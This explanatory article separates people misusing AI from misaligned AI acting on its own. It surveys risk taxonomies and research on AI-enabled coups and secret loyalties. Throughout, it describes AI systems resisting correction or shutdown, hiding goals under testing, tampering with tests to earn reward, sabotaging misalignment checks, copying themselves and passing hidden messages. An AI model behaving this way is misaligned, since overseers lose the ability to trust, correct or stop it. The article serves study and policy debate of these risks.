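# Human misuse of AI and AI acting on its own: how public and policy debate confuses two risks

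## Two dangers: people who control AI, and AI beyond anyone's control

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises two fears about power. One is that the people who control powerful AI systems will use them to dominate everyone else. The other is that the systems will pursue goals nobody gave them, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Either could leave most of humanity with no say over its future, which helps explain why people confuse the two. But the first danger comes from people and the second from the AI systems themselves, and a remedy for one can be useless against the other or even make it worse.

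Suppose that a country has replaced many of its soldiers with robots and drones, and that AI systems direct them. One night these forces surround the parliament, cut its communications and detain its members. By morning the elected government is gone. A witness in the square would see the same thing in each of these versions:

- (a) The president gave the order. The machines' developers had trained them to obey the law and to obey the commander-in-chief, and had never settled which came first.
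- (b) A hacker gave the order, using command codes stolen from the defense ministry. The president is as surprised as anyone.
- (c) Nobody gave the order. During training the system acquired a goal that its developers never intended. Parliament was about to vote on switching it off, and it acted first.

The president is a *controller*, meaning a person or body with authority over an AI system, such as its developer, its owner or a government that commands it. *Controller misuse* is a controller's deliberate use of AI to gain or keep illegitimate power over others. The hacker has access to the machines but no authority over them. *Outsider misuse* is harm that such a person does on purpose with AI, and criminals and terrorists are the usual examples. Version (c) is a case of *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Misaligned AI as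 a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) advises government agencies to treat the AI models they deploy as possible insider threats, because the models already have authorized access to sensitive networks and information.

Two questions sort the versions. Whose goal does the harm serve? And would it stop if the controller ordered it to?

| Version | Whose goal does the harm serve? | Would it stop on the controller's order? |
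|---|---|---|
| (a) Controller misuse | The president's | Yes |
| (b) Outsider misuse | The hacker's | Not until the controller wins back access |
| (c) Misalignment | No person's | No |

Telling the three cases apart requires asking about both goals and orders. Asking only about goals would group the president with the hacker, and asking only about orders would group the hacker with the runaway system.

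*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) adopts a narrow technical sense, in which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. This definition doesn't specify who those people are or what they want. The machines in version (a) are well aligned with the president's goals but badly misaligned with parliament's, so when someone calls a system aligned, it helps to ask whose goals they mean.

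### How a controller could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes in detail how something like version (a) could happen. Its starting point is that even dictators need people to carry the rifles, run the ministries and keep the economy going, and any of those people can refuse. Coups are rare in established democracies largely because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. An AI system that fully replaces a soldier or civil servant removes the possibility of refusal, unless someone designs the system to refuse.

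A plotter would not need to automate the whole army either. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Coups this small succeed when the rest of the army stays out, for example because it fears bloodshed or because nobody is sure what is happening until the coup is over.

The most overt way for a leader to do without human helpers is to use an AI workforce loyal only to him. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this by default, since lawyers, legislators and journalists would push for machines that follow the law, but they expect leaders to resist. A head of state can correctly point out that he commands the armed forces. It is also hard to say what a robot soldier should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. Generals may not trust a machine to make that judgment, and a machine that isn't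 allowed to make it will tend to obey the person giving orders. During a war, or under the threat of one, militaries may deploy these machines before anyone has settled the question.

AI models may sometimes defer to the people they report to without being asked. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. In half the trials, a cut would lift operating income past the threshold for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. In the other half, the company had already passed it. The study also varied two sentences of the instructions, which said whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive moved 8.1 percentage points closer to recommending a full cut than when it was already secured, compared with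 4.3 points for models reporting to the auditor. The difference between those shifts is small and statistically weak (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), three of the eight models showed no significant shift even when reporting to the chief executive, and the sample leaned toward older, smaller models. A follow-up on four models gave firmer support, with advice shifting by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the executive the model reported to and by 4.2 when it belonged to another executive. Recommending a budget cut is far less serious than helping with a coup, but nobody had told the models to protect their boss's interests, and they had been instructed to be objective.

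A leader who could not get lawyers to approve an openly loyal AI system might try to give it a secret loyalty instead. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* requires that someone caused the disposition deliberately and concealed it. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is best placed to do this. In their scenario, the executive orders an already obedient AI workforce to build the hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation builds it into its successors, and eventually the army buys a descendant that passes every security test and waits for a chance to act. The loyalty they describe is more flexible than a backdoor that triggers one fixed behavior, because the system would work out in each new situation what helped the person it secretly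 served.

In April 2025 they judged that AI systems could manage only basic deception of this sort, and that slipping a secret loyalty unnoticed into a prominent model would be very difficult. Kwon and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, that it is already possible to train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and that these loyalties can escape audits that examine only a model's inputs and outputs. They also mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is suggestive, but it is a secret loyalty only if someone instilled the habit deliberately.

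Sole access to the best AI might be enough to seize power, even without loyal machines in the army or the civil service. Davidson and colleagues calculate that by 2030 an AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if such systems need no more computation than a human brain does. A person with exclusive use of these copies could have them design weapons without engineers who might blow the whistle, hack the military's robots, or search the constitution for loopholes.

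Access to advanced AI could narrow to a few people for innocent reasons. Rising costs could drive competitors out, executives could restrict dangerous capabilities for safety, and human researchers would no longer need access once AI systems do the research. A short lead could also become a huge one. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone will deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic.

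These routes reinforce each other. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, the head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with obedient AI systems, has them plant secret loyalties in everything they build, and ends up commanding the combat robots around the White House, all without needing a human accomplice. Afterward, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force because AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could also discard even early supporters.

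All of this assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and they make no claim about how many leaders would try it. They think a plotter would more likely begin with modest aims than with a plan to rule. Milder misuse by the people who control AI does not require such capable systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems in use under different kinds of government, finds that the features that assist authoritarian practices do not correspond neatly to the type of regime, and that the systems need not be especially accurate or advanced.

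### How an AI system could take power for itself

Engineers can build a modern AI system without knowing what goal it pursues, because they do not write a goal into it. They train it, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for behaving as its trainers want and makes it more likely to behave that way again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this training can go wrong.

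The reward used in training only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. For example, a coding system rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Rewards also shape a system's behavior without revealing the reasons for it. A system that follows the rules for their own sake and one that follows them because someone is watching will behave the same way until no one is watching. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

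The worry that an AI with a stray goal would seek power rests on the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to develop. It holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Whether a system is trying to prove theorems, make money or protect coral reefs, it will do better with more computers, funds and influence, and with nobody able to interfere. So a system capable of dominating humanity would have some reason to do so, almost whatever its goal, even if it bore us no malice. Rendall and colleagues repeat Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builders of a hydroelectric dam, who flood an anthill without any grudge against ants.

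By the same reasoning, an AI system would have reason to resist correction, because it can no longer pursue its goals once someone switches it off or retrains it toward other ones. A system able to plan would therefore have reason to hide an unintended goal while it was weak and behave well under inspection. Later it might spread copies of itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. It would not need to be conscious to do any of this. *Loss of control* means that no human can reliably correct or stop an AI system. *AI takeover* is a more extreme outcome in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity in pursuit of their own goals.

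The most interesting objections concern the step from stray goals to seeking power. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that seizing extreme power has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that for most goals a moderate amount does about as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that for a sufficiently superior system, the drawbacks of a takeover would be small. They add that an open-ended goal, such as maximizing pleasure, always has a use for more resources, unlike a goal such as having fun tonight, and that companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. A system that can do many things at once could also seek power while pursuing its goal by better means. The reply relies heavily on the claim that the drawbacks would be small, which holds only for a system so far ahead of people that their resistance hardly matters. For a system only somewhat better than people, Sharadin's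 point about drawbacks still largely holds.

Others doubt that trained systems will have an overall goal at all. Such systems may instead be bundles of habits triggered by different contexts, as much of human behavior is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any system worth calling generally intelligent will be able to plan, and that a system that plans will recognize that power is useful. Training also selects habits for their usefulness, and seeking power could be one of them. They conclude that the argument for takeover is credible but not established, and that extensive empirical evidence would be needed to establish it. AI researchers are divided. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of them saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, which is a weaker claim than takeover.

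A system with stray goals also needs an opportunity to act on them, and AI companies may be creating one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) tracks how these companies delegate their own research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agents led 26% of research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Automatic monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Humans still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. The fear is that a misaligned agent will shape the training of its successor and sabotage the tests meant to detect misalignment, so that each generation inherits the misalignment and is more able to act on it.

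An AI's secret loyalty would spread from a chief executive's office to the army in much the same way as the deception that worries alignment researchers. Davidson and colleagues note the resemblance but distinguish the two by purpose, because a person installs a secret loyalty deliberately, while the deception emerges from training without anyone intending it.

The real incidents so far have been much smaller than any of this. Pistillo and colleagues cite misaligned agents that tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Such cases are good evidence that AI agents will sometimes break the limits their developers set, but weak evidence that they will try to take power over humanity.

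### Accidents and concentration of power

An *accident* is harm that nobody intends and that serves no goal, including any goal of the AI system. If the drones had fired on a crowd because a faulty sensor registered fireworks as gunfire, an order to cease fire would have stopped them, if given in time. A misaligned system has reason to evade such an order, and a person misusing the system doesn't want to give it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats accidents as something that makes every other risk more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate class of risk.

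*Concentration of power* is an outcome in which a few people or bodies gain power that others can no longer check. It can result from controller misuse or from drift, as when one company's AI outcompetes all the rest and governments come to depend on it. Drift of this kind isn't explained by any particular person's goal, and there may be no single order that would undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the technology can work exactly as its operators intend throughout, which distinguishes such cases from misalignment. The same paper cautions that concentration alone does not amount to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe still has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

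### Three confusions

The simplest mistake is to treat the two dangers as one. The phrase "human control", common in polls and policy texts, makes this mistake easy because it means that people direct AI but usually doesn't specify which people. In version (a), the machines are under human control throughout. A rule that required only human control would therefore forbid version (c) but allow what the president does in version (a).

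It is also easy to take evidence for one danger as evidence for the other, although some evidence does bear on both. If AI systems become very good at hacking, for example, either a president or a runaway system could use that skill. But evidence that a system reliably does what its controllers tell it is reassuring about misalignment and, if anything, worrying about misuse by those controllers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung build their paper around this tension, arguing that a would-be dictator cannot carry out a plan with AI that ignores his goals, so aligning AI with its controllers' goals gives him the tool he needs. Likewise, the behavior of the models that favored their boss's bonus is evidence about deference, but not about whether an AI system would seize power for itself.

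The remaining confusion arises when a writer names one danger and leaves out the other. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) object to a view they find common among people who expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On that view, the outcome depends entirely on alignment. If it fails, humanity loses power for good, and if it succeeds, AI solves the remaining problems. They list "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate danger alongside AI takeover. People debating the power of technology companies or governments can make the opposite omission by never considering that AI might stop obeying those institutions.

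Research can address both dangers at once. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study of AI systems that companies use only in-house, examines loss of control and the undetected build-up of power as separate threats. Its proposals include tests for AI that covertly pursues its own goals, and rules about who inside a company may use its most capable systems and for what purposes.

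## How researchers came to sort AI risks

By 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned that people could misuse intelligent machines and that the machines could pursue the wrong goals. Researchers who later drew up lists of AI risks kept the second warning, but when they wrote about misuse they mostly had criminals and terrorists in mind. Several of their lists have no clear category for a president or chief executive who uses AI to seize power.

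### Wiener's two warnings

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's book on the subject in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would gather data on production, markets and public opinion, then work out the best political decision. Dubarle feared the machine would make the state the best-informed player in every human game, able to offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation.

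Wiener answered him in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He did not expect the machine to take control by itself, because he thought it was "far too crude and imperfect" to act with anything like human purpose. The real danger, he wrote, was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He added that political leaders might do much the same without machines, through techniques just as indifferent to human possibility. Wiener was warning about controller misuse, and his argument depended partly on the machines being weak.

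Wiener's emphasis had changed by the time he wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*. After 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs that learned from experience could now beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines no longer had fully effective control over them. The machines also worked too fast for anyone to follow, so people might not realize they should switch them off until it was too late. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to fight a push-button war might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

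Wiener therefore warned that we had better be sure the purpose we give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". The word "we" obscures the problem he had raised in the book, that a governing machine could serve exactly the purpose its owner desired and still be a disaster for everyone it governed.

### Accidents, malice and structure

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, was about accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes its definition of an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". This definition covers misaligned systems as well as malfunctions, such as a faulty sensor that mistakes fireworks for gunfire. Amodei and colleagues surveyed 170 papers and proposed sorting safety problems by where in the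 technical design process things had gone wrong. The scheme takes the designer's objective as given, so if a secret police force commissioned a system to track dissidents and it tracked them well, that would not count as an accident.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, dealt with deliberate harm. Its definition covered any individual or organization that deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine the security of others. Because the definition depends on intent and not on authority over the system, it includes a government that uses its own AI against its citizens as well as a hacker.

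Accident and misuse soon became a standard pair. In January 2023, David Krueger complained in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that everything he could recall reading treated them as the only two options, except for work that mentioned "structural risk". Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had added that third category in a 2019 *Lawfare* article. Structural harms come from the situation AI creates rather than from one malicious person or one faulty machine. For example, two rival armies might each hand more decisions to AI for fear that the other will, and end up in a war that neither wanted. The new category covered power that becomes concentrated without anyone planning it, but a deliberate seizure of power still had to go under misuse, if anywhere.

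Some versions of the division left room for a dictator's use of AI under misuse. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, described a common three-way division based on who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, "the people involved" wanted it, and a dictator is plainly one of those people. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want it, but it happened through error. Grace doubted that the three labels helped much with real scenarios.

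*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, went further and discussed powerful wrongdoers. It treats concentration of power as "top-down" misuse, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. Its examples include totalitarian regimes that use AI to entrench themselves and corporations that use it to control the political system and drown out voters. Hendrycks and colleagues also recognized that reducing one kind of misuse can make the other easier, since wide access to AI helps terrorists while narrow access and strong surveillance help tyrants. But one of their remedies, structured access, has AI providers limit what users can do with dangerous capabilities. This is a sensible precaution against terrorists, but it does not limit the provider's own access.

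Other work on misuse focused on outsiders from the start. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, divides misuse into three successive stages. In the first, malicious actors gain access to the capabilities they need, though a head of state or chief executive may already have that access.

A single scheme can also define misuse in one way and sort risks in another. In their 2025 textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie name nation states and corporations among those who might misuse AI, but they put power concentration under "systemic risks", which they describe as threats that no single actor intended. Their misuse chapter covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and attacks on AI systems themselves. This leaves unclear where a reader should look for a planned coup.

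### Google DeepMind's definition of misuse

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, made the developer's intentions part of its definition of misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the laboratory's plan to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that matches highly skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Under its definition, misuse occurs when "a user intentionally uses" an AI system "to cause harm, against the intent of the developer". Using a system can mean asking it for something, modifying it or deploying it.

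They call this similar to the 2018 definition of malicious use, which required only that someone deploy AI in order to harm others. But the new definition also requires that the use go against the developer's intent, so a developer cannot commit misuse under it.

The other three risk areas in the paper don't catch the case either. Suppose that a company's leaders use their own AI to take over a country, and that the AI does exactly what they want:

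| Risk area | What it covers | Does it cover the takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately causes harm against the developer's intent | No, because the developer intends the harm |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | No, because the AI is doing what the developer wants |
| Mistakes | The AI unknowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | No, because the developer intends the harm |
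| Structural risks | Harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that build up slowly | No, because people intend the harm |

Shah and colleagues state that their areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so this gap does not contradict their scheme. They mention the subject twice. In discussing misuse, they note that AI may concentrate power among the people who control it, since they would need fewer human helpers. Under structural risks, they mention unprecedented surveillance and "dictatorship lock-in", which makes a dictatorship harder to remove. This placement is odd because dictators generally intend to stay in power. It also puts the problem outside the paper's scope, because Shah and colleagues leave structural risks for others to solve.

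Governments are harder to classify because they often use systems that someone else built. If a company sold an army robots on the understanding that they would obey the constitution, a president who ordered them to surround parliament would be misusing them under this definition. It would not be misuse if the government had built the robots itself, or if the company's leaders had joined the plot. If the developers had never decided whether the robots should obey the law over the commander-in-chief, it would be unclear what they intended. A chief executive who builds a secret loyalty into a system is also hard to classify, because "the developer" could mean him or the company he is deceiving.

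The proposed defenses follow the definition, and the developer controls all of them. It trains models to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use, restricts dangerous models to vetted customers and guards against theft. One defense could still hinder a plotter inside the company, because it limits how many people can access a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) without anyone else's agreement. The same outlook appears in the paper's account of how societies prevent deliberate harm, which lists police, military and intelligence forces among the protecting institutions. A president attempting a coup would use those forces against his opponents.

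### Two meanings of "misuse"

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Two different meanings of “misuse”* that the word covers two threats that need different remedies. The post cites TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, which appeared on October 15, 2024, so the August 2019 date given for the post in one online bibliography must be wrong.

In one of Shlegeris's meanings, weak actors gain dangerous abilities. The usual example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon it could not have made alone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make such weapons without AI and failed. Shlegeris restricts this threat to "offense-dominant" capabilities, which help attackers more than defenders. If AI strengthened both sides equally, wider access would be much less alarming.

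In the other meaning, people who are already powerful use AI to make sure no one can challenge them. A head of government might stage a coup from within and then use total surveillance to stay in power permanently, or the head of an AI company might try to become dictator of the world.

A developer can work on the terrorist problem by training models to refuse dangerous requests or by removing dangerous knowledge from their training data. Neither method does much against people who are entitled to change the training. Better security stops thieves but not these people, who already have access to the model. Shlegeris therefore suggests checks on insiders and transparency, which would make it harder for a small group to plot unnoticed.

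The separation is only partial. If a company's ordinary models refuse to help with a coup, a chief executive who wants to stage one will need a version without refusals, and the company can require several people to approve access to it. Refusals therefore help against a person who controls the company, but only if someone else guards the unrestricted version. They would do little against a government that takes over the company outright.

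Shlegeris also argues that much discussion of misuse proposes measures against terrorists while implying that they address misuse in general. People can then easily justify their work by pointing to terrorists, and also take credit for reducing the danger from the powerful, which their work hardly affects. He thinks this leads to too much investment in technical fixes and too little in limits on power. GovAI's chain and DeepMind's definition show how easily "misuse" can be narrowed to mean misuse by outsiders. They are weaker evidence that anyone overstates what their work achieves, and Shah and colleagues say that their scheme leaves things out.

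### Giving the seizure of power its own category

Several recent writers avoid the ambiguity by listing the seizure of power separately, as MacAskill and Moorhouse did with "human takeover" in 2025. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and first author of the 2016 paper on accidents, separated misuse for destruction from misuse for seizing power.

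In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published an essay titled *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak sorts the ways AI could go badly wrong into five overlapping categories: catastrophic misuse, misalignment with loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift toward authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" with no single cause. Barak guesses that the hot mess is most likely, but is particularly concerned about concentration of power. Barak notes that much of the discussion of catastrophic risk has been about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

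Barak has a practical reason to separate the families, since a remedy for one can make another worse. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies may keep them from terrorists, but it gives those governments and companies an advantage over everyone else. Spreading access widely reduces that advantage but may let terrorists use the models. A list of risks that omits concentration of power makes restricting access look safer than it is.

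The essay also describes milder abuses than a coup. For example, a government could use AI tax agents to target its political opponents, and the agents would not resign in protest. Barak also describes how power could concentrate without deliberate abuse, if AI made a small class so rich that it ended up with most of the political power. Barak thinks voters would not accept this as long as democracy survives, which makes a deliberate attack on democracy the more pressing worry.

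Not all classifications give deliberate seizures of power their own category. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, lists four pathways: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment. A deliberate seizure of power would presumably fall under harmful human use, together with terrorism.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts into three camps. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect whoever first builds superintelligent AI to gain overwhelming power over all rivals. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" agree that the technology will be fast and powerful but predict that its makers will lose control of it. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the world order, though some of them worry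 about extreme concentration of power. The first two camps differ chiefly over whether people can keep control of superintelligence. Many in the dominance camp treat the winner's power as a reason for their own side to win the race, so they portray the controller of superintelligence mainly as a foreign rival. Amadori and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether the winning state could itself remain internally stable.

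### Counting risks by cause

The largest attempt to combine these schemes also makes it hard to tell who controls the AI. *The AI risk repository* (2024), led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from published taxonomies and codes each by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The first edition attributed 51% of its 777 risks to AI systems and 34% to humans, with the rest unclear or mixed. Grey and Segerie report that the database had passed 1,600 risks by 2025 and that many do not fit cleanly into any one category.

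These percentages measure how often authors list a kind of risk, not how likely it is. They also don't show how much attention controllers receive, because "human" covers a president as well as a hacker. The repository also sorts risks by subject, but those categories don't separate controllers from outsiders either. The category for malicious actors includes surveillance and large-scale influence, which both governments and outsiders can carry out, while centralization of power comes under socioeconomic and environmental harms. To count the risks that come from controllers, someone would have to review the entries again and identify which human was responsible.

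### Why accidents and outsiders came first

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues set out to identify the obstacles to reducing accidents in machine learning. They sorted problems by stages of technical design, so an owner's desire for power didn't fit their categories. Shah and colleagues explain that they grouped risks by which remedies would work against them, and that they left out structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily supply.

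This engineering approach suits misuse by outsiders. A developer can test whether a model can help a hacker, train it to refuse, and hire people to try to get around the refusal. There is no comparable test for whether the developer's own leaders will behave well in five years.

The state of the technology probably mattered too, though this is conjecture. Wiener dismissed the autonomous machine when machines were crude and took it seriously once they could learn. In 2016, learning systems were already doing things their designers had not intended, while an AI workforce that could replace a ministry or an army was a distant prospect, so researchers may have started with the failures they could see.

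The claim that employers and funders steered the field away from the subject is also conjecture. Nearly everyone who wrote DeepMind's paper worked at DeepMind, and people may find it awkward to list their own executives as a threat. But the reasons the paper gives concern remedies, and they are plausible enough without a hidden motive. Amodei and Barak both work for AI companies and have written about the seizure of power, though in personal essays, and Barak's carries a note that the opinions are not OpenAI's. DeepMind's paper sets out a company's plan, and a company may find it harder to name itself as a possible culprit.

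## Arguments over whether the two risks can be told apart

Nearly every list of AI risks puts misuse and misalignment in separate categories. Richard Ngo, Katja Grace and David Krueger, who have all worked on AI risk, each argue that the usual categories mislead. Their criticism is fair for technical defenses, many of which work the same way whether a person or an AI causes the harm. The distinction still matters for deciding who is responsible and whom to restrain.

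### Ngo's misaligned coalition

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk drawing on research he did at OpenAI, suggested as a provocation that people stop separating misuse from misalignment. He argued that people use today's AI systems as tools, but the systems are turning into agents. A person will misuse an agent by telling it to pursue a harmful goal on its own, and what it does next will look much the same as if it had chosen the goal itself. In either case it might gather money, copy itself to other computers and hide from investigators. Only the first step differs, and Ngo doubts that this is the best place to divide the threats.

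The first step matters more than this suggests, because the person who took it is still around afterward. A president who sent machines to surround parliament can call them off. His ministers can press him to, and a court can later imprison him. Neither measure would work against machines that nobody sent. Ngo's argument is stronger if the president gives up the power to recall the machines, perhaps because he fears that someone will force him to use it. Stopping him would then no longer stop the machines, even though the goal would still be his.

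Engineers might seem to need the distinction even if nobody else does. Ngo answers with pairs of technical problems that he thinks are nearly the same:

- Watching an AI system for signs of misalignment takes much of the same equipment as watching its users for signs of misuse.
- A deceptively aligned system behaves well until it switches to pursuing something else, and a system with a backdoor behaves well until it meets a trigger that someone planted. Testers have to find the inputs that make either one change its behavior completely.
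- AI systems might hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, which is a form of steganography. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. Both are inputs that lead a model to do something bad, though a person usually writes the jailbreak.

These pairs are convincing, but they all concern monitoring and testing. Training is different because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, a more obedient system can make a malicious operator more dangerous. It also matters who does the monitoring, since a company that uses the same software to monitor its AI systems and its customers may not be monitoring its chief executive.

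Ngo also thinks the distinction is of little use in governance. He gives the example of biological weapons, which people usually treat as a misuse problem in which a company releases an open model and terrorists use it to build a weapon. The obvious remedy is to restrict the release. But Ngo points out that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and the opposite advice might apply to them. A state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases it publicly, while open models could help everyone else prepare a defense. The threat from a misaligned AI also depends on where and how widely it is deployed. One on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people, or one that runs throughout a major military.

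This is a good argument against treating "misuse" as a single problem, and Shlegeris made a similar one, but it gives little support for drawing fewer distinctions. The remedy in the example reverses because the culprit changes from an outsider to someone who controls the AI.

Ngo proposes replacing the old categories with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would both qualify. Ngo thinks we can usually tackle such a coalition the same way whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, even if nobody knows which. He would sort coalitions by size instead, since people who fear small ones worry about AI spreading too widely, while those who fear large ones worry about too few people controlling it. He suspects that American Democrats lean toward the first worry and Republicans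 toward the second, and he doesn't want AI safety to split along party lines.

Treating the two risks as one works well in an emergency. Police who cut the power to a data center don't need to know whether a person or a program is giving the orders. They do need to know afterward, because arresting a human figurehead leaves a misaligned system running, and an owner whose obedient system is retrained can still try again.

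The definition also depends heavily on the word "illegitimate", which helps least when a leader's actions are arguably legal. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of an AI safety research podcast, host Daniel Filan remarked that a president who makes the military's AI loyal to himself may be acting at least arguably within the law, and that at some point anyone who resisted him would be the one staging a coup.

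### Grace's business owner

Ngo's argument is mostly about what an observer can see, but Grace raises a problem that would remain even if we knew what everyone involved wanted.

Grace imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle otherwise. Bob suspects that if this continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably buys one anyway, much as businesses run gasoline vehicles even when their people expect climate change to be a catastrophe in the distant future. Bob turns out to be right. The systems' only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually put all the resources in the universe into a host of thriving 21st-century companies.

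This outcome could be classed as misuse, misalignment or an accident. The AI systems' own goals prevailed, but only because people like Bob knowingly chose them, which sounds to Grace like misuse. Developers or legislators may also have left the decision to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that the outcome required both a human misuser and a misaligned AI, and that an economy could quite naturally destroy the future this way.

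Bob's case is better described as misalignment that a great many people knowingly paid for than as misuse. Grace's own definition of misuse requires that the people involved wanted the bad outcome, and Bob only tolerated it. It isn't controller misuse either, because he isn't trying to gain power over anyone.

Grace is right, though, that the harm may serve Bob's goals for now and the machines' goals in the long run. It is more useful to ask whether the harm would stop on the controller's order, because that answer changes over time. In the first decade each owner can switch off his own system, though he would lose ground to rivals who keep theirs running. After a few centuries no owner can. A remedy would have to come early and bind every business at once, as limits on vehicle emissions do. It wouldn't require showing that any owner had bad intentions.

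### Krueger's complaint about "accidents"

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger argues that neither "accident" nor "misuse" clearly describes the reckless and negligent deployment he predicts. He considers such deployment the default for any unregulated technology that can do great harm to bystanders, and he thinks many of the people who build dangerous AI will know the risk. Calling the result an accident absolves the developers, some of whom almost certainly knew better. Calling it misuse suggests a supervillain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are just selfish enough to trade some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit, and racing against competitors gives them further reason to cut corners.

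Many readers replied that Krueger was reading too much into the word "accident". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. President Carter appointed a commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and its report assigned plenty of blame. Other readers agreed with Krueger, and one noted that road safety specialists are dropping the word because it suggests nobody was at fault.

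The most direct reply was that the distinction, whatever it is called, is whether the developers intended the harm their AI caused. One commenter wanted to keep a distinction of this kind because newcomers tend to assume that a warning about AI killing everyone is about people who want that to happen. The commenter complained that newcomers keep assuming this even after repeated corrections.

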